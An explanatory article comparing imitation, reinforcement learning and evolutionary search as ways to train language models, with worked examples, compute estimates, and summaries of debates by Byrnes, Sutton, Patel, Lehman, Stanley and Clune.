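# Whether AI Systems Need Reinforcement Learning or Evolutionary Search to Learn New Behaviour, and What It Costs

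## Imitation, reinforcement and evolution as ways to train a model

Large language models are neural networks that read and write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers train them in stages. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, most of it by human writers. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues this training on a smaller set of chosen examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts at tasks, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Researchers call the model before reinforcement learning the base model.

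People disagree about how much a model can learn by predicting human text. Some think it can only reproduce what the text already contains, so anything new would have to come from reinforcement learning or from evolutionary search, a family of methods that vary a system at random and keep what works. Both may need far more computation than pretraining, so progress might be slower and more expensive than the past few years suggest. Others think that prediction teaches much more than copying, or that adding a fairly modest amount of reinforcement learning is enough to produce new behaviour.

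The first view often appears as a claim about "gradient-descent imitation". That phrase runs together two choices that a developer makes separately.

### The signal and the update

Training methods differ in where the training signal comes from and in how they change the parameters, the numbers inside the network that determine its behaviour. The signal can come from human examples, which show the right answer, or from a score on the model's own attempts, which measures only how good each attempt was. To change the parameters, gradient descent moves them all a small step in the direction that most reduces a measured error or most raises a reward. Backpropagation computes that direction in one backward pass through the network. The alternative is random variation and selection, which perturbs the parameters, tests which variants do better, and moves towards those.

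Neither choice determines the other. For example, MENACE, a machine Donald Michie described in the early 1960s, learned noughts and crosses through reinforcement learning without gradients. It had a matchbox for each position, containing beads with a different colour for each move. After a game, the operator added or removed beads to reward or punish the moves.

Reinforcement learning on language models, though, normally does use gradients. According to Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, the two predominant methods are PPO and GRPO, and both compute their updates by backpropagation. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, observe that most reinforcement learning on language models "looks like supervised learning", except that the model being trained writes the outputs. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026),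 in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, go further and use one trainer and one loss for pretraining text, demonstrations and the model's own successful attempts, changing only the source of the data and the weight on each example.

Evolutionary search can also train a model to imitate text, without using gradients. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) pretrained a small language model by random perturbation alone, with up to about a million perturbed copies per step. It reached 3.40 bits per byte of unseen text (lower is better), against 3.58 for a Transformer, the standard language-model architecture, that they trained by backpropagation. This does not show that evolution is the better optimiser, because the two networks differed in design and numerical precision, and both scores are poor beside those of large models.

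| | Signal: human examples | Signal: score on own attempts |
|---|---|---|
| **Update: gradients** | Pretraining, supervised fine-tuning | PPO, GRPO |
| **Update: random variation and selection** | Pretraining by Sarkar and colleagues | Fine-tuning by Qiu and colleagues |

Reinforcement learning, the proposed remedy, also uses gradient descent, so the claim that "gradient descent only copies" cannot be right as it stands. The remaining claim is that human text, as a training signal, limits what a model can learn to do. If so, changing the optimiser while keeping the text would not remove that limit.

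There is also a mathematical reason not to overstate the importance of the optimiser. In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2021) analysed a simple form of evolution that repeatedly adds a small random mutation to all the weights of one network and keeps it with a probability that depends on the change in the loss. In the limit of small mutations, this is equivalent to gradient descent plus random noise, whether the loss comes from labelled data or from rewards. They tested the result on a 90-parameter network learning a sine curve, and the average of 1,000 evolutionary runs closely followed the path of gradient descent. The proof does not cover more elaborate schemes, such as interacting populations or mutations to the network's wiring. The case for evolution finding what gradients cannot must therefore rest on one of those schemes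 or on a different goal for the search.

"Evolution" also appears in this debate as an analogy. Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, likens pretraining to the evolution of the human species, and a model's use of the text in front of it to what one person learns in a lifetime. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* rejects a related comparison, arguing that people design learning algorithms directly rather than leaving a blind search to discover them. Both arguments are about what training resembles, not whether a given training run uses evolutionary updates.

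### Three update rules

Below, θ stands for all the model's parameters, x for a prompt, y for an answer, and p(y | x) for the probability that the model answers x with y. The symbol ∇ (the gradient) gives the direction in parameter space that most increases the quantity written after it.

**Imitation.** Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning minimise the next-token loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Adding this up over the tokens of a human-written answer y\* gives −log p(y\* | x), and a step of gradient descent is

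θ ← θ + η · ∇ log p(y\* | x)

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Each step makes the human answer a little more probable. In pretraining there is no separate prompt, and the text itself plays the part of y\*.

**Reinforcement.** The simplest policy gradient, which Ronald Williams published in 1992 under the name REINFORCE, has the model sample an answer y, gives it a reward R(y), and then applies

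θ ← θ + η · R(y) · ∇ log p(y | x)

This is the imitation step, except that the model itself writes y and the reward R multiplies the step. With a verifiable reward, meaning one that a program can compute, R is typically 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, so the model learns to imitate only its own correct answers.

The rule comes from taking the gradient of the expected reward, Σ p(y | x) R(y), which training aims to raise. The sum runs over all possible answers. Because the gradient of p equals p times the gradient of log p, the gradient of the expected reward is Σ p(y | x) R(y) ∇ log p(y | x). This is an average over the model's own answers, so sampling them gives an unbiased estimate. The reward does not need to be differentiable, so it can come from a unit test or an answer key.

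PPO and GRPO refine this rule. PPO limits how far one update can move the model, and usually trains a second network to estimate how well an attempt is going. GRPO drops the second network and compares each attempt with others at the same prompt, subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. Davis and Recht show that with right-or-wrong rewards, plain REINFORCE raises the probability of a correct answer, training only on the correct samples raises roughly its logarithm, and GRPO raises roughly the arcsine of its square root. These quantities rise and fall together, so the choice of method mostly affects how much weight hard prompts get relative to easy ones.

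**Evolution strategies (ES).** Here the randomness goes into the parameters. In the version of Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, the trainer makes n copies of the model, adds to copy i its own random vector εᵢ scaled by a small number σ, scores each copy (Fᵢ), and applies

θ ← θ + (α / nσ) · Σ Fᵢ εᵢ

where α is again a step size. The new parameters move along an average of the perturbations, with the score of each as its weight. There is no backward pass, and only the score of a finished attempt matters.

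According to Salimans and colleagues, a policy gradient has to spread credit for one final reward over every action in the attempt, so the noise in its estimate grows roughly in proportion to the attempt's length. With evolution strategies, the noise doesn't depend on length, but the number of training steps generally grows with the number of parameters that matter to the task. This is one reason few people expected the method to work on models with billions of parameters. Qiu and colleagues ran it on such models with a population of 30.

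Evolution strategies score each copy of the model as a whole, which also suits goals that span several answers. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) asked each copy a trivia question and, in a separate context, whether it knew the answer, and rewarded agreement between the two. They used evolution strategies because backpropagation cannot carry a gradient across separate runs of the model. A policy gradient method does not need a gradient to pass between runs, since it treats the reward as a plain number, but it would have to divide credit for the reward between the two answers.

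### One task under all three rules

In this example, a puzzle has three possible answers, A, B and C. Each is a single token, and only C is correct. The model gives A with probability 0.70, B with 0.25 and C with 0.05. Its only parameters are three numbers called logits, one per answer. An answer's probability is the exponential of its logit divided by the sum of the exponentials of all three logits. The learning rate is 1.

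In imitation, a person writes down the answer C. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits as the predicted probabilities minus a vector with 1 at the demonstrated token and 0 elsewhere. Here the gradient is (0.70, 0.25, −0.95). Gradient descent subtracts it, so the logit of C rises by 0.95 while the others fall, and the probability of C goes from 5% to 19% in one step. If the person had written the wrong answer A, the same rule would have cut the probability of C to 4%.

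Reinforcement learning needs no written demonstration. The model answers, and a program checks the answer. On average, nineteen of every twenty answers are wrong, so the reward is zero and the model doesn't change. In the remaining case the model happens to answer C, and the update is the same as in imitation, raising the probability of C from 5% to 19%. An attempt therefore yields, on average, one twentieth of the improvement that a demonstration yields. Song and colleagues show that, in general, REINFORCE weights each prompt by the model's current chance of success on it. *GFT* (2026) derives the same relation starting from supervised fine-tuning, which it treats as reinforcement learning with a reward only for an exact match to the demonstration and an extra weight of one over the answer's probability, which is 20 here.

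Better weighting helps to a degree. If GRPO drew twenty attempts and one was correct, the correct one would get a weight of about +4.4 and each wrong one about −0.23, so the failures would contribute too. But if all twenty were wrong, every weight would be zero. Davis and Recht say that no variant of policy gradient makes progress when neither the base model nor the engineer can produce a correct answer. Researchers disagree about how often that happens in practice, given how much a base model can produce when sampled heavily.

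For evolution strategies, suppose we make two copies of the model and change them in opposite directions, as Salimans and colleagues also did. In the first, we lower the logit of A by 0.5 and raise that of C by 0.5, and in the second we do the reverse. We score each copy by how often it answers C, which gives 10.9% for the first and 2.1% for the second. With these scores and α at 1, the rule lowers the logit of A by 0.088 and raises that of C by the same amount, which takes C from 5% to 5.8%. The exact slope of the success rate in that direction is 0.083, so the estimate of 0.088 from two scores is fairly close, and it required no calculus. It covers only one direction, and the rule needs many random directions to approximate the full gradient. If the score were the log-probability of a C that a person had written, the same procedure would be imitation.

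The toy example's three logits serve a single prompt, whereas in a real network all prompts share the same parameters. A training step on one problem therefore shifts the probabilities of answers to other problems, including answers the model has never sampled, so training on easy problems can increase the model's chance of solving harder ones.

### pass@k

Reinforcement depends on the model sometimes succeeding, so researchers need to measure how often it does. They usually use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

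Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, give three example programming problems on which their model Codex, an early code-writing system from OpenAI, passed the tests with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 per attempt. The formula then gives:

| Chance per attempt | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | about 100% | about 100% |
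| 0.17 | 17% | 84% | about 100% |
| 0.005 | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| Average of the three | 36% | 63% | 80% |

With one attempt the third problem looks hopeless. With a thousand the model would solve it more than 99% of the time.

In practice p is unknown, and substituting an estimate into the formula gives a biased answer. Chen and colleagues instead drew 200 samples per problem, counted the correct ones, and computed the chance that a random subset of k would include at least one. If one of the 200 samples is correct, this method gives a pass@100 of 50%, while the formula gives 39%.

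The measure loses its meaning if k can grow without limit. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that with an astronomically large k, even random tokens would eventually form a correct solution. They used values such as 128 and 1,024. In practice, a model's support is the set of answers it produces often enough for feasible sampling to find them, and what is feasible depends on the budget.

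### Counting compute

The budget is usually measured in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) derived the standard rule for estimating it. Running a token through a model with N parameters takes about 2N FLOP, one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The backward pass takes about 4N more, so training takes about 6N FLOP per token, while generating text takes about 2N. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) still uses two FLOP per parameter for a forward pass.

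Pretraining a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²² FLOP. Generating a 10,000-token rollout (one complete attempt at a task) takes 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, and training on it takes another 6 × 10¹⁴. PPO uses a second network, which adds to that total. Evolution strategies only need compute to generate rollouts, but they may need a great many of them.

In the toy task, with a model of N parameters, training on the demonstration takes 6N operations. Reinforcement needs on average twenty attempts at 2N each and one training step at 6N, or 46N in total, to make the same change to the model. If the correct answer had a probability of one in a thousand, the total would be about 2,006N. These figures leave out the work of writing the demonstration, so they understate what imitation requires when good examples are expensive, and they don't apply when nobody can write one, because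 imitation then has nothing to train on.

The rule also leaves out part of the attention mechanism, by which each token draws on the ones before it. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, the missing compute, as a fraction of 2N, is the context length divided by twelve times the model's width (the length of the vector it keeps for each token). That was negligible for the 1,024-token contexts of 2020. At a width of 8,192, a context of about 98,000 tokens doubles the compute for a forward pass, so 2N underestimates the compute for long rollouts.

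### Three senses of "new behaviour"

Much of the disagreement over whether a method produces anything new comes from three different uses of the word.

A behaviour can be new in the sense that it is **rare in the base model's output**. Newness in this sense depends on the model, and pass@k measures it. Answer C in the toy task is only weakly new, since twenty attempts would find it 64% of the time. If an answer had a probability of one in a billion, the 10-billion-parameter model above would need about 2 × 10²³ FLOP to find it once, at 10,000 tokens per attempt. That is more than three times the compute used for its whole pretraining.

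A behaviour can be **absent from the training data**, but this is hard to establish because few outsiders know what a large model was trained on. Chen and colleagues wrote their 164 test problems by hand for this reason, but still would not guarantee that nothing similar existed elsewhere. A cleaner method is to control the data. Song and colleagues trained a small model from scratch on a fixed corpus that included worked solutions to puzzles up to a certain size, then tested it on larger puzzles. But absence from the data does not make a behaviour rare in the output. A model that has learned to add, for example, will readily produce the sum of two long numbers that never appeared together in its training data.

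Finally, a behaviour can be **unknown to humanity**, such as a proof of an open conjecture or a strategy that no player had thought of. Yue and colleagues have this kind of discovery in mind when they recall the game-playing systems that found new Go strategies by trial and error. Strictly speaking, the sum of those two long numbers was also unknown, but people usually mean something that experts would have wanted and had not found. Such a behaviour was missing from the human-written part of the training data, but it was not necessarily rare in the base model's output, because perhaps nobody had asked a model the question before.

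## The view that imitation cannot go far beyond its data

People who think imitation has a ceiling usually accept that language models write things nobody has written before. Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of future brain-like AI, gives the example of a fluffy pink microphone that drops from a helicopter onto a stadium packed with rabbits. The scene is new, but a person can imagine it at once and answer questions about it, and so can a language model. Byrnes counts this as recombining familiar concepts, along with any other result that a reader can understand straight away. He thinks imitation can't supply new concepts that take weeks to absorb, followed by further concepts that build on those.

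### Byrnes's argument

Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, argues that artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people, will be dangerous by default. The part of his case that concerns learning goes roughly like this:

1. An AI that invents new sciences, or runs a company for years, can't be choosing its actions at random. Something has to explain how it finds the right ones.
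2. Only two explanations work in practice. Either the AI searches for actions that lead to outcomes it wants, as reinforcement learning and planning systems do, or it copies what skilled humans would do. Byrnes calls the search "consequentialism".
3. Today's language models get almost all their ability from copying, during pretraining.
4. Copying can't take a system far beyond the human data it copied.
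5. Humanity did get far beyond its starting point. With the brains they had in the Pleistocene, people invented language, science and industry, and nobody gave them examples to copy.
6. So an AI that can do what humanity did must draw on consequentialism, whether it is a heavily modified language model or something else entirely.

When a commenter asked why there should be only two explanations, Byrnes added conventional programming, which he doesn't expect to reach superintelligence, and said he would probably have heard of any other serious candidate. That guess is reasonable but unproven. Another commenter objected that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of training, so it is becoming less safe to credit pretraining with nearly everything a model can do. Byrnes replied to a similar point that reinforcement learning could use a large share of the compute without having a large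 share of the influence on what the model can do.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that copying can't go far beyond its data, which Byrnes supports with a thought experiment. Billions of language models run in a sealed datacentre for thousands of years, with no human help and no new human data. In one version they also have a virtual world to explore. Humans in a comparable position produced all of modern civilisation, but Byrnes is confident that language models as we know them would not.

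Byrnes considers two ways they could do this and doubts both. The models might keep their discoveries in the context window, the text a model can see while it answers, but he thinks they handle large bodies of unfamiliar, interlocking ideas badly there. Or they might update their own weights (their parameters), which would require a way to decide which new ideas to keep. If the rule is "whatever seems right", he expects errors to pile up until the system becomes unreliable. One reader suggested having models think for a long time and training the next model on their conclusions. Byrnes answered that the next model would learn the mistakes too, and that later rounds would build on them. The reader thought random mistakes would do little harm, and that a better model might recognise the systematic ones.

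Nobody can run this experiment, so it isn't evidence in itself, but anyone who disagrees has to explain what would correct the models' errors. Byrnes thinks any adequate answer amounts to an objective that the system pursues, in which case the progress no longer comes from imitation.

Another commenter objected that people have never lacked data, since light and sound reach them constantly. That's true, but sights and sounds are not examples of what to do, and the virtual world would also give the models something to observe.

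### Imitating a learner

*You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (Byrnes, 2026) argues that training a model to imitate a learner does not teach it to keep learning. This answers the objection that humans learn, so a good enough imitation of a human should learn too. Byrnes gives the example of a deep Q network, a reinforcement learning system that starts with random play and improves by updating its weights. Suppose a transformer watches one learn the Atari game Breakout over a million steps and trains to predict its moves. If we then freeze the transformer's weights and let it play, Byrnes says it would not keep improving over another ten million moves and end up playing far better than anything it had watched.

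An ideal predictor with unlimited computing power could consider every possible program, so it would find the deep Q network's actual learning algorithm and continue from there. Training a transformer can only find the closest match among the functions that its fixed network can compute. The deep Q network changed its weights over millions of steps, and the transformer would have to reproduce the effect using only its activations, the temporary numbers it computes as it reads. Byrnes argues that the only practical way to find out where millions of learning steps lead is to carry them out, which means running the learning algorithm itself rather than imitating it.

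He accepts that a transformer can mimic a few such steps. It might therefore imitate a person as they are today, or as they would be after a month of studying category theory, if its data contained examples of both. But it wouldn't learn the process that led from one to the other, at least not well enough to apply it to a field that doesn't exist yet.

Cole Wyeth had argued against this in an earlier exchange. He wanted better algorithms for imitating humans faithfully over longer periods, including how they learn. Byrnes asked whether a pure imitator that watched AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught game-playing system, climb from a chess rating of 0 to 2,500 could continue to 3,500. Wyeth thought a future imitator could, given a chess simulator and about as many games as AlphaZero would play, but Byrnes thought it could not.

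Many of the replies to Byrnes are about what a model can do with its own notes. One commenter pointed out that a model doesn't have to do all its learning in a single pass through the network, because it writes tokens and then reads them back. Byrnes responded with the example of a model whose training data contained nothing about matrices or anything that depends on them, but which has a pile of linear algebra textbooks in its context window. He predicts that it would fail at tricky questions that go beyond the books. He argues that eigenvectors make no sense to someone who doesn't understand matrix multiplication, and that the network has only as many consecutive steps as it has layers to work out both. For the next token it starts again with the same weights and has to make sense of its own notes just as it does the textbooks, whereas a human student succeeds because weeks of study change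 her brain.

The commenter replied that writing tokens removes the limit on consecutive steps, because the model can write down a conclusion computed in its last layer and feed it to the first layer on the next pass. Reinforcement learning might teach a model to write explanations that its early layers can use quickly. The commenter conceded that current models are bad at this and that reinforcement learning would be an inefficient way to teach it, but doubted that automating AI research requires new concepts as deep as linear algebra.

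As far as Byrnes knows, nobody has trained a model on data that excludes linear algebra. His indirect evidence is that companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data, that models get confused in very original work, and that mathematicians had not seen them produce useful new conceptual frames. The last observation is weak support now because it dates from March 2026, a long time ago in this field.

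Other commenters attributed the limit Byrnes described to the transformer architecture rather than to imitation. A transformer with D layers can carry out at most roughly D steps of gradient descent in one pass, whether imitation or reinforcement learning set its weights. A recurrent network, which carries a memory forward from step to step, has no such limit. Byrnes agreed that in principle a big enough memory could stand in for another system's weights, but he doesn't believe training would ever find that solution at a useful scale. One reader reported a toy example in which a recurrent network learned to imitate a standard strategy for choosing among slot machines over 50 steps, then kept learning successfully up to step 100. If the report is right, an imitator can keep learning for longer than any example it saw, so the obstacle would be scale.

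One commenter cited papers that train transformers on the learning histories of reinforcement learning agents. Byrnes asked whether any of these transformers had ever scored higher than the agent's best performance in the training data. He suggested ending the data before the agent finishes improving and checking whether the transformer continues to improve. The commenter first said that one paper showed this, then agreed that they had misread its graph.

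The last exchange was about mathematics systems that learn from their own proofs. Byrnes pointed out that the system they were discussing relied on the proof checker Lean to check its proofs, whereas people did mathematics long before proof checkers existed. He left the question open.

If Byrnes is right in this exchange, an imitator with frozen weights won't keep learning as a person does. His argument doesn't rule out that a language model could do so if its weights kept changing in response to scored attempts. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes says he believes language models won't reach superintelligence even with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, but he doesn't argue for this there.

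Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes about the risk from advanced AI, makes a broader and vaguer claim. In a discussion of when human-level AI might arrive, he was told that supervised learning, reinforcement learning and evolution had all created rich structure that their designers didn't understand. He answered that supervised learning goes only "a little ways away from the data" in the structure it produces, though he said he was uncertain and that distance might be a bad metaphor. He meant that such training explores a poor region of the possible structures, partly because of the data and partly because of the architecture. He argued that text carries only garbled traces of the thinking behind it, and that recovering that thinking would be like working out how a metal-casting machine works from commodity prices. His claim is hard to test without a way to measure distance from the data.

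### The era of experience

David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, are more concerned with the data running out. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they predict that a new generation of agents will become superhuman by learning mainly from their own experience. Crouse (2025), in *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*, quotes their central claim that in mathematics, coding and science, the knowledge extracted from human data "is rapidly approaching a limit". According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, they want agents that adapt over months or years and use world models, which are simulations that predict the results of actions.

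Both have since founded companies. Silver left DeepMind to start Ineffable Intelligence in London. Huang and Lin, writing for the investor Sequoia in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, say the company is building a "superlearner" that will discover all knowledge through its own experience: "No pre-training. No imitation." Sovereign AI (2026), a British government fund, announced an investment in April, and NVIDIA is working with the company on infrastructure for large-scale reinforcement learning. Kahn (2026) reported in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that the company was worth $5 billion by September. These announcements show how strongly Silver and his backers believe in the idea, but they aren't evidence that it works.

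In an interview for Sequoia's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* (2026), Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed, who co-founded Oak Lab together, argue from what they call the big world hypothesis. The world is vastly more complex than any agent in it, so an agent can only roughly approximate it and has to keep adjusting its approximations to whatever part of the world it is in. A language model can't do this because its weights stay fixed while people use it.

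Sutton calls synthetic data "a big mistake". Javed's reason is that someone has to know which synthetic data is good. For example, using synthetic data to teach a drone to navigate by echolocation would require experts who understood the problem well enough to generate the right examples, but a drone that learned from its own flights wouldn't need such experts. The interviewer objects that newer self-driving companies train largely in simulation. Javed answers that engineers had to correct the simulator whenever it differed from the real road, and that an agent should learn and correct its own simulator.

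This reply shows that simulation takes a lot of human work, but the interviewer's example is still valid because the cars do learn from simulation. Sutton also accepts that planning already works in games and formal mathematics, where the rules are known exactly. His case against synthetic data is therefore strongest for physical and social tasks.

### Patel on sample efficiency

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, describes reinforcement learning in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) as a way of generating synthetic data, in which the attempts that pass a check become new text for the model to predict. Since some attempts have to succeed first, Patel concludes that developers still need huge amounts of expert data in every field where they want the model to be competent.

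As evidence, he points to the companies that sell such data. Their job listings ask for people to turn old documents into polished Word files, or to write realistic securities filings. He says that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, and that the industry earns billions of dollars a year. GRPO also requires many rollouts, with the model attempting each task hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a student might practise a textbook problem once or twice.

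It is less certain that every skill needs its own experts. Training on one task can carry over to others, and job listings show the expertise developers pay for, which may be more than they need.

Patel then estimates that a person takes in around 200 million tokens by adulthood, at about 2,000 words an hour, while the largest models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. He calls this close to a millionfold difference, though his figures give a factor of 50,000 at ten trillion tokens and a million at 200 trillion. The gap is smaller for driving. A teenager needs about 20 hours of practice, and Patel estimates that self-driving cars use 1,000 to 10,000 times more data than that practice and 16 years of earlier physical experience combined.

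He considers several objections:

- **Evolution did our pretraining.** The human genome is about 3 gigabytes, and only 1–2% of it codes for proteins, while the largest models take up terabytes. Patel thinks evolution is more likely to have found good settings and training goals than to have stored the equivalent of trained weights. It also wouldn't explain why models need so much data for each additional skill after pretraining.
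- **People also see and hear.** Counting the senses raises the human total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. But blind and deaf people have the same general intelligence without much of that input.
- **Bigger models need less data.** The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, and Patel puts the largest models at around 5 trillion parameters, so perhaps size would close the gap.

His answer to the point about size uses the Chinchilla scaling law, which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted in 2022. It predicts a model's loss L from its number of parameters N and its number of training tokens D:

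L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the part of the loss that scaling cannot remove. The other two terms are the penalties for a finite model and finite data. Because these penalties are added together, making the model larger can remove the size penalty but leaves the data penalty unchanged.

The fitted exponents are about α = 0.34 for model size and β = 0.28 for data. When a developer divides a compute budget optimally between the two, the size penalty is β/α, or 0.82, times the data penalty. If the model were infinitely large, the size penalty would disappear, and the data penalty could grow to 1.82 times its old value without changing the loss. The data penalty varies as D^−0.28, where D is the amount of data, so the developer could cut the data by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5. Patel rounds this to 10. Going from 5 trillion to 100 trillion parameters, to match the human brain's synapse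 count, would cut the data by a factor of only 4.5.

The calculation assumes a compute-optimal model, but developers often train on more data than is optimal for a model's size. A model trained on ten times the optimal amount has more to gain from being made larger, which raises the maximum saving to about 29-fold, still far short of thousands. If the two exponents were equal, they would have to be as low as 0.1 for the saving to reach a thousandfold.

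So if the law holds far outside the range where Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it, size alone won't give models human sample efficiency. Patel concludes that humans are on a different scaling curve. People become competent with far less text, which points to a weakness in the learning algorithm more than in human text as a source. Benson-Tilsen puts little weight on such comparisons. He would be surprised if a model matched GPT-4 after training on less than ten times the text a well-read adult has read, but he doesn't think today's poor efficiency shows that human-level AI is far off.

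### What they would build instead

These authors agree that imitation has a ceiling, but they disagree about how to get past it. Silver's company plans to use reinforcement learning from the start, with no human examples. Sutton does not object to pretraining as long as the model keeps learning afterwards. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on Sutton*, sees imitation and reinforcement as complementary. He borrows a comparison between pretraining data and fossil fuels from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, in which the fuels will run out but no civilisation could have gone straight from water wheels to solar panels. Patel also thinks that inefficient training can be economical for common office tasks, because the developer trains once and spreads the expense over billions of uses.

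Byrnes expects a different algorithm, still a form of reinforcement learning, but one that plans with a learned model of the world, as he believes the brain does. In *Foom & Doom 1* he guesses that a single consumer gaming GPU could train a human-level system from scratch, and that the new kind of AI would need a thousandth of the compute that language models used in 2022. He bases this on his views about what the brain computes, and nobody has built such a system. His position shows that someone can believe imitation cannot go far beyond its data without expecting the alternative to need more compute.

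Benson-Tilsen doubts that reinforcement learning has produced much rich structure either. He says AlphaZero's networks must contain some, but wouldn't represent most interesting mathematical concepts. He is much more impressed by evolution, which he thinks searches in more varied ways than current AI does. Sutton also wants some random variation, saying in the Sequoia interview that following gradients is too slow to keep a network growing in complexity. His method, continual backprop, regularly adds new units with random weights to the network, and ordinary gradient training then determines which are useful.

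## The view that new behaviour needs open-ended evolutionary search

Sutton's random new units still serve whatever reward the designer has chosen. Researchers who study open-ended evolution think a fixed target is the problem. In their view, a system that trains towards a single goal will usually miss the "stepping stones", the intermediate steps that lead to something new, because those steps don't look like progress. If these researchers are right, reinforcement learning would run into the same trouble as imitation, whether the goal is winning a game or predicting text.

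### Deception in a maze

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley call a score deceptive when it leads a search away from the solution. Their everyday example is a Chinese finger trap, where you first have to push your fingers together to get out, although pulling them apart seems the obvious way. In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), they tested the idea on a simulated robot in a maze.

The robot has six sensors that measure the distance to nearby walls and four that show the direction of the goal, and a small neural network steers it. An evolutionary algorithm called NEAT varies the network's weights and gradually adds neurons and connections. In the ordinary version, NEAT breeds from the networks whose robots finish closest to the goal. But the mazes have dead ends that run close to the goal, so a robot stuck in one can score better than a robot that is on the right path but still far away.

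Novelty search keeps NEAT but changes the score:

1. Start with a population of small, simple networks.
2. Let each network steer the robot for a fixed time, and record where the robot stops.
3. Score each network by how far its stopping point is from those of other robots, past and present.
4. If the score is above a threshold, add the stopping point to a permanent archive.
5. Breed from the networks with the highest scores, with mutations.
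6. Repeat until a robot happens to reach the goal.

The score in step 3 is called sparseness. For a robot with behaviour x, it is the average distance to the k most similar behaviours in the archive and the current population:

ρ(x) = (1/k) · Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

where μᵢ is the i-th nearest neighbour. In the maze, dist is the squared distance between two stopping points. With k = 3, a robot whose nearest neighbours stopped 1, 2 and 3 units away scores (1 + 4 + 9)/3, or about 4.7. If they stopped 10, 11 and 12 units away, it scores about 122. The distance to the goal plays no part.

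Lehman and Stanley ran each method 40 times per maze, with a third version that bred networks at random:

| NEAT breeds from | Medium maze solved | Hard maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| Robots closest to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Robots with the most novel stopping points | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Random robots | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

On the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average, compared with about 56,000 for ordinary search. On the hard maze, selecting by distance to the goal worked no better than selecting at random. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) reports a similar result on a more deceptive maze. In 100 runs, ordinary search never solved it, while novelty search solved it 48 times.

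Novelty search relies on some knowledge of the task, because someone has to decide which differences count. Lehman and Stanley compared robots by where they stopped, and the goal is also defined by where a robot stops. When they instead rewarded robots for being an unusual distance from the goal, success on the hard maze fell to 11 of 40 runs. They also removed two outer walls, so that robots could wander into empty space and be novel without learning anything about the maze. Novelty search then succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, and ordinary search in 2.

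A system that writes text or code can also vary in endless useless ways, so its situation may be closer to that of a robot in the maze without outer walls. But a large space of behaviours doesn't always make novelty search fail. In the enclosed maze, it did about as well when Lehman and Stanley described each robot by 200 positions along its route.

These versions all used the same evolutionary algorithm, so the experiment shows that the choice of score matters, but it doesn't compare evolution with gradient descent.

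### AI-generating algorithms

Jeff Clune, a computer scientist now at the University of British Columbia, applied this reasoning to general AI. Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, proposed building an AI-generating algorithm, which would start from something simple and learn for itself how to produce general intelligence. It has three parts:

- **Architectures.** The algorithm searches for the structure of the neural network.
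- **Learning algorithms.** It also searches for the rule by which the network learns.
- **Environments.** It invents the tasks and worlds in which the network trains, and the order in which they come.

Clune gave two main reasons to expect this to work. The first is that learned components have repeatedly replaced hand-designed ones, in computer vision and elsewhere. The second is that natural evolution produced general intelligence from a simple algorithm, though it took an enormous amount of computation. He thought his approach would probably produce general intelligence before hand-designed AI did, but he was very unsure.

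The third part of Clune's proposal is meant to address deception, where rewarding progress toward a goal can steer the search away from it. Clune argues that we couldn't breed bacteria into intelligent beings by selecting those that do best on IQ tests, since every bacterium would score zero. He also argues that rewarding engineers for heating food faster would not have led to the microwave oven, which came from work on radar. He therefore wants a system that keeps generating and solving new challenges, in the hope that general intelligence will eventually be one of the solutions.

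Clune doesn't think novelty alone is enough. In nature, animals also compete within each niche, so cheetahs become faster as well as different from other animals. Quality-diversity algorithms copy this by keeping the best solution of each kind, such as the fastest tall robot and the fastest short one. If a variant of the tall robot is short and faster than the current best short robot, it replaces it. Clune calls this goal switching.

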